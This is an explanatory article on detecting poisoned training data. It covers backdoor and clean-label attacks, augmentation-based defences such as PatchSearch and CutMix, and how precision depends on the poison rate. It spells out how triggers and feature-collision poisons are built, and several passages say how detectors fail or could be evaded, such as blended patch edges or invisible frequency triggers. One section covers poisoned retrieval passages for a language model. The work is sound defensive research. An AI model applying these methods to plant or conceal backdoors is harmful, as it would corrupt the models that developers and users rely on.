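# Using data augmentation to detect poisoned training samples, and how it fails

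## Poisoned training data, augmented copies and how a detector is scored

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds training samples instead of tampering with the finished machine-learning model, and the model's owner unknowingly trains on them. The altered or added samples are called poisons, and the poison rate is their share of the training set. Such attacks are possible because developers gather too much data from the open web and outside suppliers to check every item. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public set of some 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains that the set still linked to (reported in *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026).

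A defender has to pick out the poisoned samples from a far larger number of ordinary ones, usually without knowing what the attacker did. One approach is to make altered copies of samples, then either train a classifier on the copies or observe how a model responds to them. Evaluating either method means counting its errors, and the usual counts are easy to misread when poisoned samples are rare.

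### Two poisoned images

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple attack on road-sign recognition that Gu and colleagues published in 2017. The attacker takes photographs of stop signs, pastes a small yellow square on each, and labels them "speed limit". The square is the only thing in the picture that supports the label, and it is easy to learn, so the model learns to predict "speed limit" when the square is present. The trained model still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern that sets it off is called the trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor because their images do not contain the trigger.

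Anyone who looked through those training images would notice stop signs with the wrong label. A clean-label poison removes that clue: the attacker changes the content subtly and leaves the label correct. Suppose the attacker wants a model to mistake one particular photograph of a dog for a bird. They start from ordinary, correctly labelled bird photographs and adjust the pixels of each, so that a neural network's internal description of it (its features) moves towards that of the dog photograph. Each poison x is the image that minimises

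‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the features, t is the dog photograph, b is the original bird photograph and β sets the balance. The left-hand term pulls the poison towards the dog in feature space, and the right-hand term keeps it looking like the bird it started as. A model that trains on enough of these learns to call that whole region of feature space "bird". The dog photograph, which the attacker has not altered at all, falls inside it.

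An attack can also combine clean labels with a trigger. The attacker distorts images of the target class to make their natural content harder to learn, then adds the trigger, so the model relies on the trigger instead. Careful inspection does not help much against clean-label poisons. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisons that changed an image's content but not its label.

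### Three uses of augmentation

Augmentation means changing a sample by cropping, blurring, pasting, paraphrasing or a similar operation, and the result is called an augmented copy. Developers routinely augment training data because a model trained on many variations of an image tends to perform better on new images. The same operations can also suppress a poison's effect during training, produce examples for training a detector, or probe a trained model.

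In suppression, the defender trains on the whole set and relies on augmentation to break up the poisons, without identifying them. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Mixup averages two images and averages their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image over another and splits the label by area. In the backdoor test, the researchers put a 4×4-pixel patch on every training image of one class, then showed the trained model patched images of a different class. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time. CutMix reduced its success rate to 36% and raised accuracy on clean images from 85% to 94%, because the model could no longer identify the patched class by the patch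 alone. Mixup left the attack's success rate at 100%, because averaging two images keeps the patch whole and tied to its class, whereas CutMix often cuts through it.

The ranking of the augmentations changed with the attack. Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack that hides faint, optimised noise in training images, here 1% of them. Mixup cut its success rate from 90% to 45%, and CutMix only to 75%. An attacker who knew about the defence, and prepared the poisons on a model trained with the same augmentation, still succeeded 72% of the time against mixup. The strongest augmentation tested made several copies of each image with patches blacked out and trained on the copy the model did worst on. It limited the informed attacker's success rate to 20%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 86%, so the claim in the paper's title that there is no accuracy tradeoff does not hold for its strongest defence.

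Later work still uses the idea but does not rely on it. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) uses mixup to spread a trigger across images of every class, which weakens the trigger's association with one label. However, it only adds mixup to two other defences that had already cut attack success from 90% to 1%. A survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), credits mixup and CutMix with diluting triggers, but rates most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy attacks.

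Detection instead aims to list the poisons. The obvious tool is a classifier that separates poisons from clean samples, but there are few known poisons to train it on, since an investigation may confirm only a handful. In the default set-up of Han and colleagues, the defender has 22 checked images, two of which are poisons. A neural network can overfit such a small set, memorising all 22 images without learning anything that applies to new ones. Han and colleagues argue that taking features from a ready-made network and training only a small classifier on them does not solve this, because clean-label poisons differ from clean images in fine detail. Features that preserve this detail have many dimensions, and in so many dimensions a huge number of different boundaries can fit a few dozen points.

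Their own solution is to score each remaining image by its similarity to the checked images, without fitting anything to those images. Another solution is to use augmentation to make more examples. The defender can produce variations of the confirmed poisons, or can create synthetic poisons by altering samples to stand in for real ones. PatchSearch, for instance, takes a patch from a suspect sample (one that an earlier step marked as possibly poisoned), copies it onto other images and trains a classifier on them. However, the editing can leave its own traces, called augmentation artefacts, and the classifier may learn those instead of the poison.

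Probing requires no known poisoned samples to learn from. The defender runs a trained model on a sample and an augmented copy of it, then compares the two predictions. VisionGuard, for example, transforms an image and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. Defenders hope that a prediction based on a trigger will respond to the transformation differently from one based on the object in the image. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) uses VisionGuard as a baseline.

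### Counting a detector's errors

A detector either flags or passes each sample, and each sample is either poisoned or clean. A confusion matrix is a table of how often each of the four possible outcomes occurs. For example, a training set of 100,000 samples might contain 500 poisoned ones, a poison rate of 0.5%, and a detector might flag 98% of the poisoned samples and 1% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
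|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 490 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 500 |
| Clean samples | 995 (false positives) | 98,505 (true negatives) | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,485 | 98,515 | 100,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of poisons that the detector flags, here 490 out of 500, or 98%. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags, here 995 out of 99,500, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisons, here 490 out of 1,485, or 33%. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. In this example it is 0.49.

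Plain accuracy, the share of all samples that the detector sorts correctly, is almost useless in this setting, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.5%, higher than this detector's 99.0%.

### Why precision depends on the poison rate

Recall and the false positive rate each use a single row of the table, so the balance between poisons and clean samples does not affect them. Precision uses a column, and there the balance matters a great deal. Write π for the poison rate, R for recall, F for the false positive rate and N for the number of samples. The set contains πN poisons, and the detector flags πRN of them. It contains (1 − π)N clean samples, and the detector flags (1 − π)FN of those. Precision is the flagged poisons divided by everything flagged, and N cancels:

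precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

If R stays at 0.98 and F at 0.01, precision depends only on how much of the test set is poisoned. If half of it is, precision is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.005), or about 99%. If 0.5% of it is, precision is 0.0049 / (0.0049 + 0.00995), or about 33%. In the second case, raising recall to 1 increases precision only from 33.0% to 33.4%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold instead, to 0.001, increases it to about 83%.

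| Poison rate | Precision at F = 0.01 | Precision at F = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

As a rough rule, half of the samples that a high-recall detector flags will be poisons when its false positive rate is about equal to the poison rate. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers most often test poison rates of 1% and 5%. The bottom row of the table uses the poison rate from the expired-domain attack on LAION-400M.

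Strong recent detectors have results close to these figures. Against one clean-label attack at a 1% poison rate, Han and colleagues removed an average of 995.1 images, including 489.6 of the 500 poisons. That is a recall of about 98%, a false positive rate of about 1% and a precision of 49%. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rebuild each sample's features from those of known clean images and examine what is left over. On a patch backdoor, also at a 1% poison rate, they report 98.2% recall and a 1.02% false positive rate, so precision is again about 49%. On another attack, at a 0.5% poison rate, they caught every poison with a 0.98% false positive rate, but only about a third of the flagged samples were poisons.

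Similar results can look different because papers define the false-positive rate differently. Han and colleagues calculate it among removed examples, which makes it one minus precision, and report 50.8%. Yang and colleagues report a nearly identical result as 1.02%.

A balanced test set can hide much more. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for a language model that looks up passages in a document store before it answers. The poisons are false passages in the store rather than training samples, but the arithmetic of detecting them is the same. The main filter leaves out one retrieved passage at a time and compares the model's answers. As a side analysis, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to tell poisons from genuine passages by the text alone. On the question-answering dataset Natural Questions, with the poison rate given as 5%, BERT reached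 a precision of 0.851 and a recall of 0.228, so it missed more than three in four poisons but was apparently right about most of the passages it flagged.

The reported accuracy of 0.594 is consistent with the reported precision and recall only if about half of the test pairs were poisons, which makes the false positive rate about 0.04. If only 5% of the data were poisons, the same classifier's precision would be about 0.23. The reported precision also stays between 0.84 and 0.85 as the stated poison rate rises from 5% to 30%, which is consistent with a test set that was half poisons throughout. A different classifier in the same work, trained on signals such as how the answer changes when a passage is removed, has a recall of 0.79 and a false positive rate of 0.42. Its reported precision of 0.53 would drop to about 0.09 with 5% poisons.

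Stein and colleagues varied the poison rate of the test data. VisionGuard's precision on CIFAR-10 rose from 17% at a 5% poison rate to 70% at 15%. Part of that rise is expected, because precision increases with the poison rate even when a detector's error rates stay the same. But the detector also behaved differently, since the false positive rate implied by their figures fell from about 12.5% to about 5%.

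Their own system, DBOM, uses a pretrained image-and-text model to recognise the trigger and the object in a picture separately. At a 5% poison rate on CIFAR-10, they report 97.2% recall and 98.9% precision on trigger designs included in DBOM's training. These figures seem inconsistent with their reported overall accuracy of 97.9%, because that recall and precision would give an accuracy of 99.8%. If the accuracy is right and simply counts correct poison-or-clean decisions, the reported recall implies a precision of about 71%. Perhaps accuracy here also requires naming the right trigger, in which case the reported precision could be correct.

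### What each error costs

Stein and colleagues accept slightly lower precision in return for higher recall. They argue that missing a poisoned image can do far more harm than flagging a few clean images by mistake, "especially when clean images make up the majority of the dataset".

A filter can remove most of the poisons without stopping the attack. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters collections of images paired with text. Its filter removed 91% of the poisons from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but after training the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, slightly more than with no filter. In a separate control, attack success was 79% when only the poisons that the filter had found were deleted, and 1.55% when all of the poisons were deleted.

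Other attacks need more of their poisons to succeed. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 training images, Han and colleagues found only half of the poisons for one clean-label attack, yet its success rate fell from 30% (six of twenty trials) to 10% (two of twenty). The size of the effect is uncertain with so few trials, but the same recall can evidently weaken some attacks much more than others.

Contrary to the second half of the argument, the clean majority seems to make false positives more important. When 99.5% of the data is clean, one percentage point on the false positive rate affects 199 times as many samples as one point on recall. In a set of a million images with 100 poisons, the example detector would flag 98 poisons and about 10,000 clean images, which is not "a few". The false alarms are also not a random sample, because rare and unusual clean examples are the most likely to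 look suspicious. When Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on data with no poisons, it discarded 5–10% of each single-source collection and 20% of a mixed one. They warn that uneven removal could change the make-up of the remaining data. Such losses are avoidable in some settings, as SCR flagged nothing on three unpoisoned datasets.

Which error matters more depends largely on what happens to a flagged sample. If the defender deletes it and has plenty of data, the priority Stein and colleagues choose is hard to fault. Yang and colleagues deleted everything SCR flagged on CIFAR-10, about half of it clean in some tests, and the retrained model's overall accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of what perfect removal gave. The loss was larger in the attacked class, where accuracy was 93.0% rather than 95.3%. False positives matter more if a person has to review every flagged sample. At 1% precision,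 the reviewer sees 99 clean samples for each poison and may well not recognise a clean-label poison. A flag is even weaker as grounds for acting against whoever contributed the data, and Li and colleagues caution against treating it as proof of malice.

### Testing the retrained model

Recall does not show whether an attack survives, so a full evaluation also deletes the flagged samples, retrains the model, and measures its accuracy on clean test data and the attack success rate. The attack success rate is how often the retrained model does what the attacker wanted on the attacker's inputs. For a backdoor, those inputs contain the trigger. For an attack on a single photograph, researchers repeat the whole experiment and count the runs in which the model misclassifies that photograph as the attacker intended.

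Judging a detector by attack success alone can make a crude method look good. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with an earlier defence, EPIC, on a clean-label attack, which succeeded 5% of the time under either defence. SAGE discarded 897 images on average. EPIC discarded 20,174, about 40% of the training set, with only around 60 of them poisoned. In another of their tests, a detector called FLARE cut a backdoor's success rate to 7%, compared with 27% for SAGE. But the model trained on the data FLARE kept correctly classified only 55% of clean images, compared with 95% for SAGE.

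A control can show whether it matters which samples are removed, or only how many. Yang and colleagues deleted as many images from each class as SCR had, but picked them at random. On CIFAR-10, the attacks then succeeded 94% of the time on average, compared with 0.5% after SCR.

Many published evaluations omit accuracy on clean data. In the review by Abad and colleagues, about 65% of the defences presented at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences were reported with an attack success rate, but only about 48% and 39% with accuracy on clean data. Without clean accuracy, readers can't tell whether a low attack success rate comes from an accurate detector or from a model that now performs badly in general.

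## Copying a suspect patch onto other images to train a classifier

PatchSearch finds a suspect patch in the training data, then copies it onto other images to make synthetic poisons. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for models that learn from images without labels. MoCo and BYOL, two methods for training such models, teach a model to match augmented copies of the same image. The resulting features are useful for many tasks, and someone can train a small classifier on them with only a few labelled examples.

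With no labels to falsify, the attacker pastes a small square onto images of one category, say Rottweilers, and the model learns to associate the square with Rottweilers. A classifier built on the model's features then tends to label any image containing the square as a Rottweiler. Tejankar and colleagues assume that the defender has no labels or trusted clean images and doesn't know the trigger or the target category.

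### Finding a patch that acts like a trigger

The defender first trains a model on the whole dataset, including the poisons, so that the model learns the backdoor. PatchSearch then clusters the images by their features in this model, using k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of 1,000 centres. The trigger strongly influences the features, so poisons tend to fall into the same clusters.

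PatchSearch next uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. There is no classifier at this stage, so PatchSearch treats the image's similarity to each cluster centre as a class score. The heatmap then shows which parts of the image most affected its cluster assignment. PatchSearch cuts out the 60×60-pixel window with the highest values as a candidate trigger.

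In a clean photograph, that window might contain a dog's face. To tell a trigger from an ordinary object, PatchSearch pastes the window onto 1,000 test images and counts how many move to the cluster of the image it came from. This count is that image's poison score. The test images are the ones closest to their own cluster centres, which makes them hard to move, so a real trigger should move many more of them than a dog's face does. They do not all have to be clean, but using too few makes the score unreliable. When the target category was ambulances, only 5% of the 20 top-ranked images were poisons if PatchSearch used ten test images, compared with 80% if it used 316 or more.

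Scoring every image this way would be wasteful, so PatchSearch starts with two random images from each cluster. It gives each cluster the highest score found among its sampled images, drops the lowest-scoring quarter of the clusters, and samples the rest again, repeating until no clusters remain. It scores 2,000 images in the first round, 1,500 in the second and about 8,000 altogether, or 6% of the dataset used in the main tests. It then uses the 20 top-ranked patches to train the classifier.

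The defender does not know how large the trigger is, and a window of the wrong size gives most images similar scores. Tejankar and colleagues therefore suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one whose scores vary most relative to their mean. In their tests, that size also put the most poisoned images in the top 20.

### Training on labels that are partly wrong

For each training image, PatchSearch picks one of the 20 patches at random, resizes it to between 20 and 80 pixels across, and pastes it at a random place. It labels the pasted version 1 (poisonous) and the original 0. PatchSearch trains a small neural network to separate the two groups, then runs the network on the original dataset and removes every image it labels 1.

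Some of the 0 labels are wrong, because the real poisons are still among the originals. With about 127,000 images and a poison rate of 0.5%, roughly 650 images contain the trigger but have the label 0. If the 20 patches are genuine, the trigger also appears in about 127,000 synthetic poisons with the label 1, so it has the right label about 200 times as often as the wrong one. A classifier that learns this general pattern will flag the real poisons despite their labels. But the classifier may instead memorise individual images, in which case it would learn to pass the real poisons.

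PatchSearch has several safeguards against this:

- It leaves the 10% of samples with the highest poison scores out of the training data. This removes some of the mislabelled poisons, but the search scores only a small part of the dataset, so many others can remain.
- It applies strong augmentation during training, so a mislabelled poison rarely looks the same twice.
- It stops training early. This normally requires a validation set with known labels, so PatchSearch makes a proxy by treating the 20 top-ranked images as poisons and the 20 lowest-ranked as clean, and keeping both groups out of the training data. It checks the F1 score on this set every 20 steps and stops when ten checks in a row show no change.
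- It trains five classifiers and averages their predictions, which makes the results more stable.

Training also lasts at most 2,000 steps of 32 images each, or 64,000 images in total. This is about half the size of the dataset, so the classifier has little opportunity to memorise any one image. But the proxy validation set comes from the same search as the patches, so if the search has picked the wrong patches, the classifier will score well on the proxy set by recognising them.

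### Recall, precision and the value of the classifier

The main tests used ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 training images in 100 categories. The attack pasted a 50×50-pixel trigger, about 5% of the image area, onto half of the target category's images (a poison rate of 0.5%) or all of them (1%). The results are averages over ten target categories, each with its own trigger. ResNet-18 is a small image network and ViT-B is a larger one.

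| Model used for the search | Poison rate | Poisons in top 20 | Recall | Precision | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 0.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 1,115 |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 0.5% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 1% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 59.5% | 2,368 |

These figures imply false positive rates of roughly 0.4% to 0.9%. The average precision somewhat overstates the overall precision. In the second row, a recall of 98.8% means that about 642 of the 1,567 removed images were poisons, or only 41%. An average of ten precisions can exceed the overall precision when a few target categories produce most of the false alarms, which is probably what happened.

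Losing these clean images did little harm. With ViT-B at a 0.5% poison rate, removing the flagged images and retraining lowered accuracy on clean images only from 70.6% to 70.2%. It cut the attack success rate from 34.5% to 0.8%, close to the 0.5% measured on a model trained without poisoned images. The method also worked, with 99.7% recall and 54.8% precision, when the attacker added 700 poisoned food photographs to the training set to attack a later food classifier.

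A defender who skipped the classifier and just removed the images with the highest poison scores could miss most of the poisons or discard many clean images. In the ResNet-18 test, 84 of the 100 highest-ranked images were poisons, but that is only 13% of the roughly 650 poisons, and the ranking gets worse further down. Even when Tejankar and colleagues scored every image in the dataset, reaching high recall sometimes meant very low precision. One likely reason is that the score depends on Grad-CAM finding the right window. If the window misses the trigger, a poison gets an ordinary score. The classifier avoids this problem because it looks at the whole image.

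Tejankar and colleagues found the classifier unnecessary in one setting. On CIFAR-10, with an 8×8-pixel trigger on aeroplane images, they used the search alone and removed the 10% of clusters that ranked as most poisonous. This removed every poisoned image and cut the attack success rate from 61.9% to 8.2%, against 7.4% for a model trained on clean data. However, only about 250 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, and a tenth of the clusters would hold about 5,000 images if the clusters were of similar size, so precision would be around 5%.

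The classifier's accuracy also depends on the patches it learns from. Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, reran PatchSearch on ImageNet-100 with Rottweilers as the target and a 0.5% poison rate. Only two of the top 20 patches were right, and the classifier's precision was 5.4%. Their own method, PoisonCAM, follows the same overall plan but replaces Grad-CAM. It covers different regions in augmented copies of each image and looks for the region whose removal moves the image to another cluster. PoisonCAM got 19 of the top 20 patches right and raised the classifier's precision to 49.3%, with higher recall.

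It is unclear why the rerun went so much worse than the original tests, but the search seems sensitive to its settings. In an appendix test with ambulances as the target, 80% of the top 20 images were poisons when PatchSearch scored 6.4% of the dataset, but only 45% were when it scored 3%. Even with poor precision, PatchSearch cut the attack success rate in the Rottweiler rerun from 63.9% to 0.4%. If it caught nearly all of the poisons, its precision of 5.4% means that it removed about 12,000 images. Across ten target categories, Qian and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 4.8% after PatchSearch and 0.7% after PoisonCAM.

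### Running the search on clean data

When Tejankar and colleagues ran PatchSearch on a dataset with no poisons, it removed about 6,000 clean images, or 5% of the total. Retraining without those images made the model only slightly less accurate.

That is more images than PatchSearch removed from any of the poisoned datasets in the table above. The search always passes on 20 patches, whether or not any of them is a trigger. After an attack, nearly all of them show the same square, so the classifier has a specific pattern to learn. Without an attack, they presumably show whichever ordinary details moved the most test images. A classifier trained on these could easily detect something similar in thousands of photographs.

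A defender who doesn't know whether the data was poisoned therefore can't treat the removals as evidence of an attack. The precision of about 50% applies only if the data is poisoned. If a defender screened ten datasets of this size, with only one of them poisoned, at a rate of 0.5%, the ViT-B figures imply that PatchSearch would remove about 55,600 images in total. About 640 of those, or 1.2%, would be poisons.

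A defender can learn more from the 20 patches than from the list of removed images. Tejankar and colleagues point out that inspecting the poisons PatchSearch identifies can confirm an attack and perhaps help trace where the images came from. If 19 of the 20 patches contain the same odd square, a person will see it in a few seconds. Finding no trigger is much weaker evidence that the data is clean, because only two of the 20 patches would have shown the trigger in the rerun by Qian and colleagues.

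### Augmentation that hides the backdoor from the search

i-CutMix adapts CutMix, which pastes pieces of one image onto another, to unlabelled images. Tejankar and colleagues compared it with PatchSearch, and the two worked best together. These are the results for ViT-B at a 0.5% poison rate:

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 34.5% |
| i-CutMix | 75.6% | 4.9% |
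| PatchSearch | 70.2% | 0.8% |
| PatchSearch, then i-CutMix | 75.2% | 0.4% |

The defense depends heavily on what the augmentation pastes. In a test with Rottweilers as the target, an undefended model mistook 1,412 of 4,950 images containing the trigger for Rottweilers. Training with i-CutMix cut this to 268. When black boxes were pasted instead of pieces of real images, the count was 1,333, and with boxes of random noise it was 1,480. Tejankar and colleagues think that pieces of real images force the model to judge the picture as a whole, because a single patch no longer reveals what the rest shows. They also used PatchSearch's scoring on models trained with clean data to measure how strongly individual patches affected the clusters. i-CutMix reduced the total effect by 71% for ResNet-18 and 45% for ViT-B.

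PatchSearch finds a trigger by its effect on the clusters. If augmentation makes the model less sensitive to small patches, pasting the trigger onto test images moves fewer of them to other clusters, and the trigger no longer stands out. Tejankar and colleagues therefore train one model without i-CutMix, deliberately leaving it easy to attack, and use it to find and remove the poisons. They then train the final model with i-CutMix on the remaining data.

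The same difficulty arises when a model resists the attack. With ResNet-18 trained by MoCo-v2, the attack succeeded only 14.2% of the time, and only about half of the 20 top-ranked images were poisons. Taking fewer or more images from the ranking did not help, so Tejankar and colleagues cleaned the data for this model with the list from ViT-B instead. If a search finds nothing, the model used for the search may simply not have learned the backdoor well, and another model trained on the same data could still learn it.

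Most of the added time goes to training the extra model, which took about 16 hours in the ViT-B tests, while the search took another hour and a half. The defender may be able to stop this training early, since the backdoor can appear well before training ends. In one run with Rottweilers as the target, the backdoor was stronger after 60 passes through the data than after 200. But with ambulances as the target, it was only about a third as strong at 60 passes as at 200, so the safe stopping point depends on the attack, which the defender knows nothing about.

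### Why the marks of pasting help here

Pasting a patch leaves marks, such as a straight border and a sudden change in colour or lighting. In PatchSearch's training data, the defender has pasted a patch onto every image labelled 1 and no image labelled 0, so a classifier could learn to separate the two groups by these marks alone. In many settings, this would ruin the detector, because real poisons would not have the marks.

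The attacker also made the real poisons by pasting a square onto a photograph, so a classifier that has learned only to spot pasted squares would still flag them. This probably helps explain why a classifier trained entirely on synthetic poisons catches 98% of the real ones, but that is an inference from the design that the experiments don't establish.

The Rottweiler rerun fits this explanation. Eighteen of the 20 patches were wrong, yet removing the flagged images almost eliminated the backdoor. Perhaps two genuine patches were enough, or perhaps the classifier had learned to flag anything that looked pasted. Paste marks can't explain every flag, however, because the classifier also flagged 6,000 images in the clean dataset, which contained none of the attacker's squares. To distinguish the two possibilities, the defender could run a control by pasting harmless patches onto some of the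 images labelled 0, so that a pasted patch no longer gave away the label, and checking whether recall on the real poisons dropped.

If the inference is right, an attacker could weaken the classifier by blending the edges of the square into the photograph, even if the search still found the trigger. Other triggers would defeat both the search and the classifier. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) describes a trigger that strengthens particular frequencies in the image. It is invisible even when magnified 20 times and is designed to survive the augmentation used in training. It has no small window that PatchSearch could cut out, or border that the classifier could recognise.

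Tejankar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, PatchSearch, assumes a patch smaller than the main objects in the picture. In tests against another attack, *CorruptEncoder* (2022), PatchSearch caught only 17 of 650 poisoned images (2.7%) when the trigger was a large, faint overlay, which violates that assumption. It still caught only 37.1% when the trigger was an ordinary patch, apparently because the attack placed the patch against many unrelated backgrounds, which made the poisoned images' features more varied.

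### Detecting poisons without making any

Some newer defences don't filter the training data. *DEFUSE* (2026), for example, checks the images that people submit to a finished model by reconstructing each one from its features and comparing the meaning of the original with that of the reconstruction. Others still filter the training data, but without pasting patches or training a classifier. Two of these work on captioned images, the kind of data used to train CLIP. CLIP is a widely used type of model that learns to give an image and its caption similar features.

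Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, also begin by training a model on the suspect data. They then look only at how isolated each image is among the model's features. Let d(q) be the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour. One of their scores is

score(q) = (1/k) Σ d(q) / d(o)

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o. The score is high when q lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. It requires no augmented copies, and so leaves no augmentation artefacts to learn.

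This is compatible with PatchSearch, which relies on poisons lying close together, because Huang and colleagues compare each image with a random batch of about 2,000 others. At a poison rate of 0.01%, such a batch will usually contain no other poisons, so a poison's nearest neighbours are clean images some distance away. At higher poison rates, the batch contains more of them. With k set to 16, the score still worked almost perfectly at 5%, but at 10% it did little better than chance until Huang and colleagues raised k to 256.

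Huang and colleagues mostly report AUC, the probability that a random poison scores higher than a random clean image. For a patch trigger at a 0.01% poison rate, with a ResNet-50 image network, AUC was 99.86%. Catching 95% of those poisons meant flagging 0.25% of the clean images. Because poisons were so rare, only about 4% of the flagged images were actually poisoned. Results also depended on the model. For a patch trigger added only to images whose captions already named the target, AUC was 97% with ResNet-50 and 71% with a vision transformer. Huang and colleagues suggest searching with ResNet-50 and then training any desired model on the cleaned data, much as Tejankar and colleagues used ViT-B to clean the data for a different model.

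The main test of filtering removed the highest-scoring 10% of 2.3 million captioned images. For the 0.01% patch attack, this discarded about 230,000 images to remove about 230 poisons, a precision of 0.1% at best. The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero, while accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. Removing 1% would have been enough against this trigger, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure of that. Two of the other attacks still succeeded 10% and 15% of the time after the full 10% was removed.

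Some of the images the detector flagged in the original, unpoisoned collection were placeholders for pictures that were no longer available. Huang and colleagues also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. They reconstructed a trigger from these pictures, and adding it to other images made their model match the images to that caption 92% of the time. The same procedure aimed at a great white shark worked only 45% and 13% of the time in two attempts. The cake pictures seem to have created a backdoor by accident. They are false positives if the goal is to detect deliberate attacks, but a developer would probably still want to remove them.

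Li and colleagues' TraceGuard checks whether each image and its caption fit together in the context of the whole collection, using features from a public CLIP model instead of training a model on the suspect data. For example, it finds the ten most similar images and measures how closely their captions resemble this image's caption. It also makes copies of the caption with one phrase deleted at a time. If deleting a phrase makes the caption much more like those of similar images, the attacker may have added that phrase. TraceGuard ranks the samples by several such measures and uses the overlap near the top of the rankings to decide how many to remove.

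Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with the detector from Huang and colleagues on 19 attacks. TraceGuard had an average recall of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 5.4%, compared with 7.4% and 3.8% for the older detector. On the patch backdoor, TraceGuard caught every poisoned sample, while the older detector caught 4.8% of them and flagged 4.95% of the clean samples, which is no better than picking samples at random.

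That is very hard to reconcile with the near-perfect AUC that Huang and colleagues reported for patch triggers. Their method needs features from a model that has learned the backdoor. If the model had not learned it, the features would contain little sign of the trigger and the detector would perform at about chance, as it did here. The patch test also used about 100,000 samples, far fewer than the original collection, and a model may learn the backdoor less distinctly from so little data. Either could explain the gap, so the comparison is weak evidence that looking for isolated images does not work.

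TraceGuard's results vary more than its average suggests. In the main comparison, it caught every poison from an attack called BadCLIP++, but only about 6% of the samples it flagged were poisoned. The reported figures imply a poison rate of about 0.3% in that test. When Li and colleagues resampled the data to vary the poison rate, TraceGuard caught none of that attack's poisons at any of the four rates below 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time. Switching to a different version of the public CLIP model also cut recall on this attack from 100% to 1%. On another attack, varying the poisoned captions between two wordings cut recall from 100% to 13%.

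TraceGuard also does not solve PatchSearch's problem with CorruptEncoder, even though it caught all of that attack's poisons and removed no clean images. CorruptEncoder poisons images that have no captions, so Li and colleagues added a caption with the correct category name to each one, which a defender with unlabelled images could not do. The attack also succeeded only 0.02% of the time in their set-up with no defence.

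Like PatchSearch, TraceGuard cannot identify a dataset as clean. If no candidate removal amount gives a clear enough contrast between suspicious samples and the rest, it removes the smallest amount, 1% of the data.

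## Training a detector on altered clean images when no poison is known

PatchSearch makes its synthetic poisons from patches found in the suspect data, so it depends on the search finding the trigger. A defender can avoid the search by altering clean images in ways that resemble known kinds of attack, then training a classifier to tell the altered images from the originals. Zeng, Park and colleagues built such a detector in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021). It examines one image at a time and needs neither class labels nor a model trained on the suspect data. However, it needs clean images, and it works well only if its input is an image's frequencies instead of its pixels.

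### An image as a sum of waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Slow waves (low frequencies) describe gradual changes in brightness, and fast waves (high frequencies) describe abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For an image of N₁ × N₂ pixels, the transform gives one number, or coefficient, for each combination of a horizontal frequency j and a vertical frequency k:

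D(j, k) = w(j) w(k) Σ g(x, y) cos[π(x + ½) j / N₁] cos[π(y + ½) k / N₂]

Here g(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at position (x, y), w is a scaling factor, and the sum runs over all pixels. The transform produces as many coefficients as there are pixels, and reversing it recovers the image exactly.

Suppose a row of eight pixels brightens evenly from 100 to 170. With the usual scaling, and ignoring signs, the slowest wave has a coefficient of about 64 and the fastest about 0.5. Raising the fourth pixel from 130 to 255 (white) creates an abrupt change in brightness, which lowers the slowest wave's coefficient to about 52 and raises the fastest wave's to about 62.

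Most of a natural photograph resembles the unaltered row, because colours usually change gradually and sharp edges cover little of the picture. On average, the strength of a wave in natural images is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its frequency. The high frequencies therefore contain very little, so anything added there is easy to detect.

### Why triggers add high frequencies

Zeng and colleagues averaged the frequencies of thousands of clean images and compared them with the same averages for images containing one of eight published triggers. Every trigger added a clear excess at high frequencies.

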